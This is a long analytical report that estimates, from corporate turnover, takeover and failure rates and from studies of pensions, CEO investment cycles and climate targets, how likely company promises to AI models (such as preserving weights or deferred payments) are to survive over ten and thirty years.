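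The board changed more than the management did, as three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left as part of the settlement. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors, so replacing most of them transferred control of the company without any sale of shares. Adding this event to the probable change at Stability AI and the two hiring deals gives four changes of control, or 8.1% a year. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation adds no further change because the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

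The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they didn't prevail because they couldn't run the company without its staff. A promise that depends on a board overruling management is therefore weaker than the board's legal powers suggest.

### Changes of owner elsewhere

Several other AI companies have changed hands since 2023. Elon Musk's xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. A record of legal owners would show two changes, but Musk controlled the business throughout. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which it confirmed in 2026, is more significant because Hugging Face stores and distributes the weights of many models from other developers. A developer that relied on Hugging Face to preserve its models would now be relying on a company with a new owner, even if the developer's own ownership had not changed.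 Amazon also made a hiring and licensing deal with the start-up Adept in 2024, as Google did with Character.AI.

These cases show what can happen but not how often, since they come to mind only because something happened. Including them in the cohort would add events without adding the uneventful years at developers that nobody bought.

### What raises or lowers a developer's risk

A company's size protects it from takeover only if no buyer can afford it. Meta's payment valued Scale AI at $29 billion, which would deter most buyers but did not deter Meta, one of the richest. Every probable or partial transfer of control in the cohort happened at a private company. None of the nine listed signatories lost its independence, and some are among the few companies that could buy the others.

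The effect of founder control is harder to assess. Founders or co-founders ran ten of the fifteen companies at signing, and three of those ten have left, about 9% a year. One of the five other chief executives has left, about 6% a year. These numbers give no sign that founders are more secure, but they are too small to show that founders are less secure. Voting control can prevent a dismissal, and probably would at Meta, where *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) found Zuckerberg still in charge in October 2026. But it can't stop a founder from accepting a better job, and Suleyman and Wang both left for much larger companies.

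Dependence on outside capital raises the risk most for developers that spend more than they earn. In the dot-com period, investors' quarterly commitments to internet venture funds fell 98%, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Internet companies made 44 share offerings in the third quarter of 1999 and none in the last quarter of 2000.

Goldfarb and colleagues also found that the start-ups' survival was unrelated to whether they had received private investment or how much. They suspect that investors pushed companies to grow too fast, believing that the first to become large would win the market. The cost of that growth may have cancelled out the advantage of having more money. If AI developers are also growing too fast, a large funding round is weaker evidence than it seems that a developer will last.

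A share offering lowers some risks and raises others. It brings in cash and makes the company less dependent on a few private investors. It also gives outsiders votes, unless the founders keep special shares, and exposes management to activist investors and takeover bids. Early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research that links the collapse of internet share prices in 2000 to the end of these waiting periods, when insiders, who had been less optimistic than the market, sold their shares. If a developer has yet to list, it is therefore uncertain who will own most of it a year or two later. An analyst should treat its current owners as temporary until the offering is complete and the first big sales are over.

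### Rates to carry forward

We can combine the cohort with the general rates by treating each general rate as a chosen number of extra company-years of data. If we count the 11.8% departure rate for S&P 500 chief executives as 50 company-years, it contributes 5.9 departures. The nine listed signatories add one departure in about 30 company-years, for a total of 6.9 departures in about 80, or 8.7% a year. The same method lowers the yearly takeover rate for US listed companies from 4.64% to 2.9%.

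The weight of 50 is a judgement about how closely a typical large company resembles an AI developer. The general rate is based on far more data than that weight suggests. With a weight of 500, the cohort hardly affects the results, which are 11.3% and 4.4%. The larger weight is safer for long promises because three years of a boom are poor evidence about the next thirty.

The private companies need separate rates because the general figures for listed companies fit them badly.

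| Yearly rate | Large listed developer | Private, venture-backed developer |
|---|---|---|
| The company closes | 0.5–3% | 8–14% |
| Control changes | 0.6–4.6% | 5–15% |
| The chief executive changes | 9–12% | 15–20% |

For private developers, the low closure rate is the rate for information workplaces in their second five years, and the high one is the dot-com rate. The low rate for changes of control counts only the one probable change at Stability AI, and the high rate counts all three deals. For chief executives, the low rate comes from the cohort and the high rate from the general record of start-up founders. The largest private developers fall between the two columns, because few buyers could afford them but they still depend on investors.

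The start-up rates apply only to the next few years. A private developer that lasts ten years will probably have gone public or been acquired by then, and an analyst should then switch to the rates for listed or acquired companies instead of compounding the start-up rates for thirty years.

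## Estimating whether a promise survives a new leader or owner

Takeover and turnover rates show how often a promise passes to a new leader or owner, but not how often the new one keeps it. Estimating survival also requires the carry-over probability, c, which is the chance that a promise is still honoured after one such change. If the outcomes of successive changes are independent, a promise survives k changes with probability c^k. About half of promises would survive three changes if c were 80%, and about 86% would if c were 95%.

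The outcomes of successive changes are probably not independent, because some promises are easier to keep than others. Suppose half of a company's promises are so easy to keep that no successor would drop them, and the other half have a 60% chance of surviving each change. The average c is 80%, but 61% of the promises survive three changes, compared with 51% if every promise had a c of 80%. A promise that has already outlasted two chief executives should therefore be given a higher c than a new one.

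Nobody has measured c for promises to AI models, because these promises are too recent to have been through many changes of leader or owner. The closest evidence is about workers' pensions, chief executives' investments and companies' climate targets.

### What the law makes a successor keep

A company's contracts and debts belong to the company itself, so they stay the same when a new chief executive takes over or a buyer acquires its shares. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the debts and duties of both. Section 259 of Delaware's General Corporation Law makes this the rule for Delaware corporations, which include Anthropic and most other large US companies.

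This protection has gaps. A buyer that purchases a company's assets instead of its shares can usually leave the liabilities behind, unless it agrees to take them on or a court decides that the sale was really a merger. A bankrupt company can reject many of its unfinished contracts, leaving the other side to claim damages alongside other creditors. Even outside bankruptcy, courts usually order a company that breaks a contract to pay money instead of doing what it promised, which can fully compensate a lender but can't restore a model whose weights the company has deleted.

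Policies and public statements have much weaker protection. A company can normally rewrite its own policies. Either can occasionally create legal duties, for example when investors lose money because a statement was false. But a company is rarely legally bound to do something just because it said it intended to.

| Form of promise | Who can enforce it | What a successor must do to drop it |
|---|---|---|
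| Contract or debt | The other party, in court | Renegotiate, pay damages or go through bankruptcy |
| Formal policy | Usually nobody outside the company | Approve a new version |
| Public statement | Usually nobody | Stop acting on it |

A promise made only to an AI model isn't a contract, however formal its wording, because an AI is not a legal person. Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights is somewhere between a policy and a public statement. If a future owner deleted the files, no outsider would have an obvious right to sue. Investors would struggle to show a loss, because deleting an old model would hardly move the share price. A promise of payment can be stronger if the company signs a contract with a legal person, such as a foundation.

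### New owners and unwritten promises

In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that some takeovers are profitable because the new owner can break promises that nobody wrote down. Their argument has five steps:

1. A company asks workers to do something costly now, such as learning skills that are useless elsewhere, in return for good treatment later.
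2. The two sides can't write the later treatment into a contract, because it depends on circumstances they can't foresee.
3. Shareholders therefore appoint managers known for keeping their word, and the workers trust them.
4. Once the workers have done their part, breaking the promise would raise profits, but these managers refuse to do it.
5. A hostile buyer replaces the managers, breaks the promise and keeps the gain. Because it expects that gain, the buyer can offer shareholders a premium over the market price.

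Shleifer and Summers gave the example of the investor Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA, in which they estimated that the unions gave up wages worth more than the whole takeover premium.

In the proposed deals with misaligned models, humans would also keep their side only after they had what they wanted. If Shleifer and Summers are right, such a promise is most at risk when the company is bought by someone who didn't make the promise and has no reputation for keeping promises like it.

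In *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers*, Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach (1990) tested the argument on hostile and friendly takeovers of US companies in the 1980s. Some pension funds held more money than they needed to pay the benefits employees had already earned. A company could legally close such a plan, secure those benefits and take the surplus. Employees lost no written entitlement. But companies had often raised pensions voluntarily to keep up with inflation, so many employees had reason to expect the surplus to help pay for later increases.

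Within two years of a hostile takeover, 15.1% of buyers had taken surplus pension money, compared with 8.4% after friendly takeovers. This difference fits the breach-of-trust argument. But when buyers took the money, it averaged only about 11% of the takeover premium, so broken pension promises were probably a small part of what made takeovers profitable.

Later research on wages reached a similar conclusion. Rosett (1990), in *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?*, compared union pay settlements before and after takeovers and found that workers' losses could account for only a small share of shareholders' gains. TWA therefore seems to have been unusual.

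Defenders of takeovers also dispute that taking a pension surplus breaks any promise. The company had to cover any shortfall in the fund, so shareholders could reasonably claim any surplus. Many companies that had not been taken over also withdrew surpluses in the same decade, which shows that existing managers break such expectations too. Neither argument makes a promise to a model much safer, because a new owner can easily drop any promise vague enough for its maker to dispute.

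In the pension study, 85% of hostile buyers and 92% of friendly ones took no surplus from the pension fund for at least two years. These are high estimates of c for an unwritten promise, because some funds had no surplus to take. If only half the funds had one, the shares among buyers who could have taken it would be about 70% and 83%. The study also covers only one kind of promise over a short period, and a buyer who left the pension fund alone may have cut jobs instead. Most takeovers are friendly, so the friendly figure is more useful to an AI developer.

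### New chief executives and their predecessors' projects

Companies change chief executives far more often than they change owners, so a small chance that each new chief executive will reverse a promise can matter more over a decade than a large chance that a new owner will. The best evidence on reversals comes from investments, because there is a clear record of who made them and who ended them.

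Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, studied large companies' acquisitions that turned out badly, meaning that the company later sold the business at a loss or the press described it as unprofitable. Companies were more likely to sell these businesses around the time the chief executive changed. This was true whether the old chief executive had resigned or retired, so it was not just a result of boards dismissing people for bad deals. Selling acquired businesses is also common in general. Steven Kaplan and Weisbach (1992) found in *The Success of Acquisitions* that, by the end of 1989, buyers had sold almost 44% of the large businesses they bought between 1971 and 1982.

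Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016) studied several thousand chief executives of US listed companies from 1980 to 2009 in *CEO Investment Cycles*. They found that companies sell or close more of their operations early in a chief executive's tenure and invest more later. The yearly investment rate is about 6 to 8 percentage points lower in the first three years than afterwards, a difference comparable to the effect of a business cycle. The pattern holds whether the previous chief executive was dismissed or left in the ordinary way. Pan and colleagues think new leaders get rid of failing projects that their predecessors were unwilling to abandon, then overinvest as they gain influence over the board.

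Selling a business isn't the same as breaking a promise, and these studies don't give a value for c. They do suggest that promises are most at risk in a successor's first three years, when the successor is reviewing everything the company spends money on, and that the most exposed are those that cost money and bring in nothing visible. A large deferred payment to a retired model would look like one of these, especially to a successor who had opposed it. Stored weights would probably attract less attention, because a company can keep them for years without anyone having to approve a large expense.

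### Public pledges when they fall due

Climate targets are closer to the promises AI developers make, because they are voluntary and public, they fall due years later, and no one can sue if a company misses them. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. The companies had reported the targets to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses. Each target ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of the relevant emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

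| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before saying how it ended | 320 | 30.7% |

Companies that missed their climate targets were therefore much more likely to stop mentioning them than to report the failure. For example, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived, and the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

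Some companies that stopped reporting on their targets may have met them anyway. Jiang and colleagues could check only those that had promised to cut total emissions, and found that 63.2% of them would have missed their targets. If the same share applies to all 320 companies that stopped reporting, about 118 would have succeeded, which raises the share of targets met to 72%. The pandemic explains little of the lapse in reporting, since only 15% of the unreported targets disappeared in 2020.

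Even the 61% may be too high, because the results rely on companies' own reports. A company that met one target counts as successful even if it quietly dropped another, and the sample leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP. Companies with 2020 targets also had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP.

The study didn't record whether the companies had changed leaders, so we can only use it to set rough limits on c. Suppose half of the companies had a new chief executive before the target fell due, as would happen in about five and a half years at the recent S&P 500 turnover rate. If every company that kept its leader met its target, the companies with new leaders met only 22% of theirs. If new leaders made no difference, those companies met 61%, or 72% if we count the quiet successes. The true value of c is probably nearer the upper figures, because some targets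 were too hard for anyone to meet.

Companies had little reason to fear missing their targets. Only three of the 88 that reported a miss received any media coverage for it, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet announcing a target had improved a company's ratings and press coverage. Admitting failure may even have hurt share prices. All three companies in the news had admitted failure in their own reports, and shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 6% and 4% around the time the articles appeared. Two falls are weak evidence, but the risk of one might give a company a reason to keep quiet about a missed target.

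It would be even easier for a company to stay silent about breaking a promise to a model. Investors, campaigners and CDP's yearly questionnaire put some pressure on companies to report their emissions. Nobody outside Anthropic routinely checks that the weights of retired models still exist, and the models can't check. But keeping files is much cheaper and simpler than rebuilding factories or replacing aircraft, so fewer companies would fail for lack of money or technology. The climate results are therefore a better guide to expensive promises, such as deferred payments, than to weight storage.

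### A pledge dropped by the people who made it

A promise can lapse without a change of leader or owner, as one did at Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the company committed to pause the training or release of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Dario Amodei was still chief executive when Anthropic dropped that commitment 29 months later, in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

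Anthropic weakened the pledge before dropping it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A model that recorded only whether the pledge was still in force would not have captured this change.

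Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness than safety.
- The strictest safeguards, such as protecting weights against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

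Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put it more bluntly in a TIME interview that Futurism quoted, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that he regarded the first version as a draft to improve. He argued that rigid commitments are hard to get right in a fast-changing field and can force a company into actions that don't make anyone safer. He accepted that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Karnofsky joined the company full-time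 in January 2025, more than a year after it made the pledge, which shows that responsibility for a promise can pass to someone new while the chief executive stays the same.

Critics objected more to how Anthropic had presented the old policy than to the new one. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises people had relied on, which would make its future commitments harder to believe. He cited Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Both still thought it better to abandon the pledge openly than to keep one the company would not honour. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release dangerous models and that other developers would weaken their own policies. They were still mildly favourable overall, partly because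 they had never expected the company to pause and partly because it had kept all its existing safeguards.

Anthropic kept the protections it was already paying for and dropped the commitment to pause, whose main cost lay in the future. Among promises to models, preserving weights resembles the protections it kept, since the company does it every day at modest cost, while a large payment due in twenty years resembles the pause.

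A company may drop a promise and still do what it had promised. In October 2026 Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No pledge required this, and the company had listed its shares eleven days earlier. Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still described stopping or pausing AI development altogether as neither feasible nor desirable.

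The company has also met at least one of the public goals that replaced its firmer commitments. It had promised to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards by January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished it in October 2026. This is weak evidence, because the company both set the goal and judged the result. Such goals are also easy to change. By July 2026 the policy that requires them had gone through nine versions in less than three years.

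One dropped pledge isn't enough to estimate how often companies drop pledges, but it shows that a company can break a promise even while the same people are in charge.

### Ranges for the carry-over probability

The ranges below are judgements informed by this evidence. They give the chance that a company still honours a promise three years after one change of leader or owner. By then, the successor has usually finished reviewing what the company does. The ranges assume that the company survives, to avoid counting company failures twice.

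| Form of promise | After a new chief executive | After a new owner |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that a person or organisation can enforce | 95–99% | 90–98% |
| Formal policy | 70–90% | 40–75% |
| Public statement | 50–80% | 20–60% |

The contract figures are high because the law binds the successor, but below 100% because successors can renegotiate, pay damages or buy only the assets. For policies, the climate results suggest that well over half of voluntary commitments survive several years. A single change of chief executive should end fewer commitments than that whole period does, so the range starts at 70%. Public statements rank lower because they often have no responsible staff and no procedure for changing them, so a successor can drop one without deciding to.

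The figures for new owners are the least certain. They are lower than the pension results because those covered only two years and included funds with no surplus to take. A buyer also usually has its own policies, which may replace the promisor's without anyone intending to break a promise.

A promise's position within its range should depend mainly on its cost and on whether anyone would notice if the company broke it. Preserving a model's weights is cheap but hard for outsiders to check, so that promise belongs in the upper half of the range for a public statement, or in the range for a policy if the company has written it into its internal rules. A promise to pay a model a large sum belongs near the bottom of either range unless a contract protects it.

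These ranges leave out promises that lapse between changes of leader or owner, as Anthropic's pause pledge did. The climate results give a rough idea of that risk. If a typical target ran for eight years, a survival rate of 61% to 72% implies a loss of about 4% to 6% a year. Some of those losses happened under new chief executives, so an analyst who applies the carry-over probability separately needs a lower rate to avoid counting them twice. About 2% to 4% a year is a reasonable judgement for a policy or public statement, with the lower end for promises that are easy to keep.

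## Combining the rates into estimates for ten and thirty years

A company's promise can end in three main ways: the company fails, a new owner drops the promise, or a new chief executive does. The yearly rates of company failure, ownership change and chief executive turnover, together with the probabilities that a new owner or chief executive will keep the promise, are enough to estimate how long it will last.

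### The formula

The estimate needs five inputs:

- f is the yearly rate at which companies fail.
- a is the yearly rate at which buyers acquire them.
- c is the yearly rate at which they change chief executive without a takeover. (In the previous section, c stood for the carry-over probability.)
- qa is the chance that the promise carries over to a new owner.
- qc is the chance that it carries over to a new chief executive.

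Failure always ends the promise, so all of f counts. An acquisition ends it only if the new owner drops it, which happens with probability 1 − qa. If buyers acquire 2.6% of companies a year and half of them drop the promise, acquisitions end 1.3% of promises a year. The same reasoning applies to a new chief executive. A promise can end only once, and the rates of separate endings add up, so the total rate at which promises end is

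h = f + a(1 − qa) + c(1 − qc)

The chance that a committed promisor still exists after T years is then

P(T) = exp(−hT)

Medical statisticians add rates in the same way when patients face more than one possible outcome. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes each outcome's rate as a momentary force that draws a patient out of the starting state.

We can check the chief executive term by considering each possible number of changes separately. At 13% a year, a company averages 1.3 changes per decade. If they happen at random, the chance of no change is 27%, of one change 35%, of two 23%, of three 10% and of four or more 4%. With a qc of 0.7, the promise has a 70% chance of surviving one change, a 49% chance of surviving two, and so on. Weighting these chances by the probability of each number of changes gives a 68% chance that the promise survives the decade's chief executive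 changes, the same as exp(−0.13 × 0.3 × 10).

The formula assumes that the rates are constant and that an acquired company faces the same risks under its new owner. It also leaves out promises that lapse while the leader and owner stay the same, which we add later.

### A typical listed company

For a listed company, f is 0.5% and a is 2.6%, both from the causes of exit that Daepp and colleagues recorded. A c of 13% lies between the counts of chief executive turnover that exclude takeovers, at 11% to 12%, and those that include them, at 14% to 16%. Suppose that half of new owners keep the promise. With a qc of 0.7, the total rate is

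h = 0.005 + 0.026 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.057

or 5.7% a year.

| Chance that a new chief executive keeps the promise (qc) | Yearly rate of loss (h) | Half-life | After ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 22 years | 73% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 5.7% | 12 years | 57% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 8 years | 44% | 8% |

The stock-exchange record gave a higher acquisition rate, 4.64%, and the S&P 500 count for 2025 gave a lower rate of chief executive turnover, 11.8%. Using both rates with a qc of 0.7 gives 53% after ten years and 15% after thirty, so the choice of sources matters much less than the choice of qc.

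### A giant and an AI developer

Giant companies on Hannah's 1912 list were acquired at a rate of about 0.6% a year and failed at a rate below 0.1%, which we round up to 0.1%. His study has no figures for chief executives, so we use the modern rate of 13%.

The estimate for an AI developer uses the acquisition rate of 2.0% and the chief executive turnover rate of 8.1% among the fifteen companies that made safety promises in 2023. None of those companies closed, but a failure rate of zero would be unrealistic over thirty years, so the estimate uses the 0.5% rate for listed companies. In every case, qa is 0.5.

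| Promisor | qc = 0.9, ten / thirty years | qc = 0.7, ten / thirty years | qc = 0.5, ten / thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 73% / 39% | 57% / 18% | 44% / 8% |
| Giant at 1912 rates | 84% / 60% | 65% / 28% | 50% / 13% |
| AI developer at the cohort's rates | 79% / 50% | 68% / 31% | 57% / 19% |

The giant company is far more likely than the ordinary listed company to stay independent, but its promises are only a little safer over ten years. This is because both companies change chief executive at the same rate, and a new chief executive can drop a promise even if the company stays independent.

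The AI developer's figures are too favourable because they depend on three years in which few chief executives left. Using the S&P 500's chief executive turnover rate of 11.8% instead of the cohort's 8.1% lowers the middle estimate to 60% after ten years and 22% after thirty. The cohort is also so small that the ten-year probability ranges from 93%, with all three rates at the favourable end of their 95% ranges, to 17%, with all three at the unfavourable end. All three rates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but the cohort alone still leaves a wide range of probabilities plausible.

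The ranges that combine the cohort with general records are more useful. For a large listed developer, they are 41% to 70% after ten years and 7% to 35% after thirty, again with a qa of 0.5 and a qc of 0.7.

A private, venture-backed developer needs two stages because its high early risks won't last for decades. The exponent is then the sum of each stage's rate times its length:

P = exp(−(h₁T₁ + h₂T₂))

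The rates for private developers give an h₁ of 15% to 28% a year. If h₁ applies for the first five years and the listed-company rate of 5.7% applies afterwards, the promise has a 19% to 36% chance of surviving ten years and a 6% to 11% chance of surviving thirty. If the rate instead stayed at 15% a year throughout, the chance of surviving thirty years would be about 1%.

### How the answer changes with the test

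We use the same inputs for all four tests of whether a promisor remains. The legal entity lasts until the company fails, assuming that every acquired company continues as a subsidiary. The same owners remain until the company fails or is acquired. The same chief executive remains until any of the three events happens, assuming that the chief executive always loses the job in a takeover. The last row uses qa = 0.5 and qc = 0.7.

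| Test | Yearly rate | Listed company, ten / thirty years | Giant, ten / thirty years | AI developer, ten / thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legal entity exists | f | 95% / 86% | 99% / 97% | 95% / 86% |
| The same owners control it | f + a | 73% / 39% | 93% / 81% | 78% / 47% |
| The same chief executive runs it | f + a + c | 20% / 0.8% | 25% / 1.6% | 35% / 4.2% |
| Someone with authority still intends to keep the promise | h | 57% / 18% | 65% / 28% | 68% / 31% |

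For a listed company, the legal entity is almost five times as likely to last thirty years as a committed promisor is, so judging a promise by the entity's survival overstates its chances. Judging it only by the chief executive's tenure understates them, since most promises that survive thirty years will have passed through several successors.

The third row's total rate for a listed company is 16.1%. Kaplan and Minton found a rate of 15.8% when they included takeovers and distress, so the separate rates add up to about the right total.

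### Which input matters most

In the middle estimate for a listed company, new chief executives account for 3.9 of the 5.7 percentage points lost each year, new owners for 1.3 and failures for 0.5. The next table changes one input at a time across its plausible range and holds the others at their middle values.

| Input | From best to worst value | After ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
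| Failure rate (f) | 0.5% to 3% | 57% to 44% | 18% to 9% |
| Acquisition rate (a) | 0.6% to 4.6% | 63% to 51% | 24% to 13% |
| Carry-over to a new owner (qa) | 0.75 to 0.2 | 60% to 52% | 22% to 14% |
| Chief executive turnover (c) | 9% to 16% | 64% to 52% | 26% to 14% |
| Carry-over to a new chief executive (qc) | 0.9 to 0.5 | 73% to 44% | 39% to 8% |

The carry-over probability for chief executives, qc, has by far the largest effect. Chief executives change five times as often as owners in this example, so raising qc by 0.1 helps five times as much as raising qa by 0.1. But qc is a judgement, whereas the acquisition and turnover rates are based on thousands of cases.

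For an enforceable contract, company failure becomes the main danger, because the contract also binds a new chief executive and qc is therefore close to one. Raising the annual failure rate from 0.5% to 3% would cut a contract's chance of surviving thirty years from 66–81% to 31–38%.

For policies and public statements, we also add the previous section's lapse rate (2% to 4% a year) to h. The figures below use the listed-company rates and the carry-over ranges for each form of promise.

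| Form of promise | After ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that a person or organisation can enforce | 87–93% | 66–81% |
| Formal policy | 37–64% | 5–26% |
| Public statement | 27–54% | 2–16% |

Without lapses, the ranges for a policy would be 55–78% at ten years and 17–48% at thirty. An estimate that leaves out lapses is therefore too optimistic for any promise the company can freely abandon.

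### Counting one upheaval twice

The formula counts takeovers twice if the turnover rate already includes them. The middle estimate for a listed company after thirty years is 14% with a turnover rate of 15.8%, which includes takeovers, and 22% with a rate of 11.0%, which excludes them. The 13% rate in the worked example may include a few takeovers, which would make the example's results slightly too low.

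A related error comes from counting events separately when they happen together. In the AI cohort, three of the four changes of chief executive came with a probable or partial transfer of control, at Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI. If we include all three transfers (a = 6.1%) and all four changes of chief executive (c = 8.1%), the formula counts seven occasions on which someone might have dropped a promise, when there were only four.

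If a joint change of owner and leader leads to a single decision about the promise, with a 50% chance of keeping it, the three joint changes should count only in the acquisition term, leaving only Adobe's change in the turnover term. The ten-year estimate then rises from 55% to 66%, and the thirty-year estimate from 17% to 29%. The same overlap affects the cohort's figures in the earlier tables, but less, because they count only Stability AI's transfer. Removing the overlap would raise the middle estimates from 68% to 72% at ten years and from 31% to 37% at thirty.

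Events can also be linked without happening together. Poor results make a company more likely to fail, accept a takeover bid or replace its chief executive. We can still add the rates if each one describes companies that also face all the other risks. But changing one rate and leaving the others alone, for example to estimate how long promises would last if no company failed, can be misleading, because some companies rescued from failure might accept a takeover bid a year later. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* warns that data recording only the first outcome cannot show whether the risks are independent, because we can't observe when the other outcomes would have happened.

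### Averages that hide different risks

If half of a group of companies lose promises at 2% a year and the other half at 10%, 30% of the promises remain after thirty years, because 55% survive in the safer half and 5% in the riskier half. Applying the average rate of 6% to every company would give an estimate of only 17%.

The gap is small after ten years, when the mixed group has 59% of its promises left, compared with 55% at the uniform rate. It then widens because the riskier companies drop out sooner. By year thirty, 92% of the surviving promises belong to the safer half, and the group's yearly loss has fallen from 6% to 2.7%, although each company's own risk has not changed.

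A promise in this group has a 59% chance of surviving its first decade. If it does, it has a 68% chance of surviving the second, and if it survives that, a 74% chance of surviving the third. Things that have already lasted a long time tend to last longer still. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this tendency arises even when each thing's risk is constant or rising, as long as we are uncertain how large the risk is, although people often assume that it requires risk to fall with age.

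This applies to qc. If we think 0.9 and 0.5 are equally likely, we should calculate the survival probability for each and average the results, which gives 24% after thirty years. Averaging the two values of qc first gives 18%. The higher figure is right when there is no evidence about which kind of promisor is involved, but it is too high when there is good evidence that qc is low.

Real groups may differ less than those in the invented example. Coates and Kraakman divide chief executives into owners, who leave at 11.0% a year, and managers, who leave at 14.6%. Both rates include takeovers. The overall rate implies that owners run about a fifth of the companies. Treating the two groups separately raises the estimated share of chief executives still in post after thirty years only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Companies could differ much more in how seriously they take their promises.

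A long record doesn't guarantee survival, either. Daepp and colleagues note that the Japanese company Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest in the world, dated from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

### Thirty years from a short record

Few records cover companies for thirty years, so analysts often extrapolate from shorter ones. The American workplaces that opened in March 1994 show how much the estimates depend on the length of the record. Issues in Labor Statistics (2010) gives the share still open after fifteen years, and the other shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics series used earlier. Each row below uses only the record up to the age shown and assumes that the average closure rate over that period continues.

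| Years of data | Share still open | Average yearly rate (h) | Predicted share open after thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 10.9% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 26% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| 23 | 18.0% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

Every prediction is below the roughly 13% that Rim reports, and the one from five years of data is too low by a factor of almost nine. Besides the heavy early losses, lasting differences between strong and weak businesses may explain part of the error, but we can't separate the two effects from the survival figures alone.

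For AI developers, the error could go the other way, because a rate taken from three boom years would not reflect a later shakeout. The evidence on carry-over probabilities also covers a short period. The pension study followed new owners for two years, so a thirty-year estimate assumes that their behavior in those years is some guide to the next twenty-eight.

### Whether rapid AI progress makes the rates irrelevant

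All of these rates come from a world in which people run companies and new technologies take years to spread. Someone who expects AI to take over most research and management could reasonably say that the rates are of little use for predicting the next ten years, let alone thirty.

Business leaders have made similar claims before. Hannah, writing in the 1990s, mentions the fashionable view that unusually rapid technical change and freer trade had made the ranking of large companies exceptionally unstable. He found that the ranking had been comparably unstable earlier in the century, when trade was more restricted and economies grew more slowly. This gives some reason to doubt that the present is unique, but the reason is weak here because no technology in his period could have replaced the managers themselves.

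During three years of very fast progress in AI, the 2023 signatories changed owners and chief executives somewhat less often than ordinary large companies. This early result could easily be luck, and the greatest disruption may still be ahead.

Base rates are a starting point, and someone who expects upheaval can specify how much to adjust them. If events in the company's life happen twice as fast, h doubles, and the middle estimate for a listed company falls from 57% to 32% after ten years and from 18% to 3% after thirty. If they happen three times as fast, the ten-year estimate falls to 18%, the same as the thirty-year figure at the original rate.

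Some changes would be sudden, such as a catastrophe or a political upheaval after which no company controls its own affairs. We can account for these with a separate probability. For example, a 20% chance of such a break before the promise is due multiplies the estimate by 0.8, lowering it from 57% to 45%. Company records provide almost no evidence about how likely such a break is, so that probability has to come from a forecast about AI.

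Fast progress could also make some promises more likely to be kept, by making them fall due sooner. Redwood Research expects most of a model's payment to stay in escrow until society is stable. Suppose rapid progress brings that moment forward from twenty years to five. Even if it also doubles h, the chance of still having a committed promisor at that point rises from 32% to 57%. A promise to keep weights for the lifetime of a company has no such date, so faster progress only adds risk.

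The objection therefore applies most strongly to precise thirty-year figures. It is a much weaker reason to ignore turnover altogether, because even a developer that avoids every catastrophe will still have to replace its chief executive.

### What a government might compel

The formula leaves out the possibility that a government might nationalise a developer, force it to sell its models, or order it to delete or hand over their weights. This omission makes the estimates too high, although a law requiring companies to preserve weights would work in the opposite direction.

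Six of the hundred giants of 1912 lost their independence through nationalisation, a rate of about 0.1% a year. Adding that rate to the middle estimate for a listed company would lower the thirty-year figure by half a percentage point. But all six were French or Russian, and only 17 of the giants were based outside the United States, Britain and Germany. Among those 17, the rate was about 0.5% a year, and adding that rate instead would lower the thirty-year figure from 18% to 15%.

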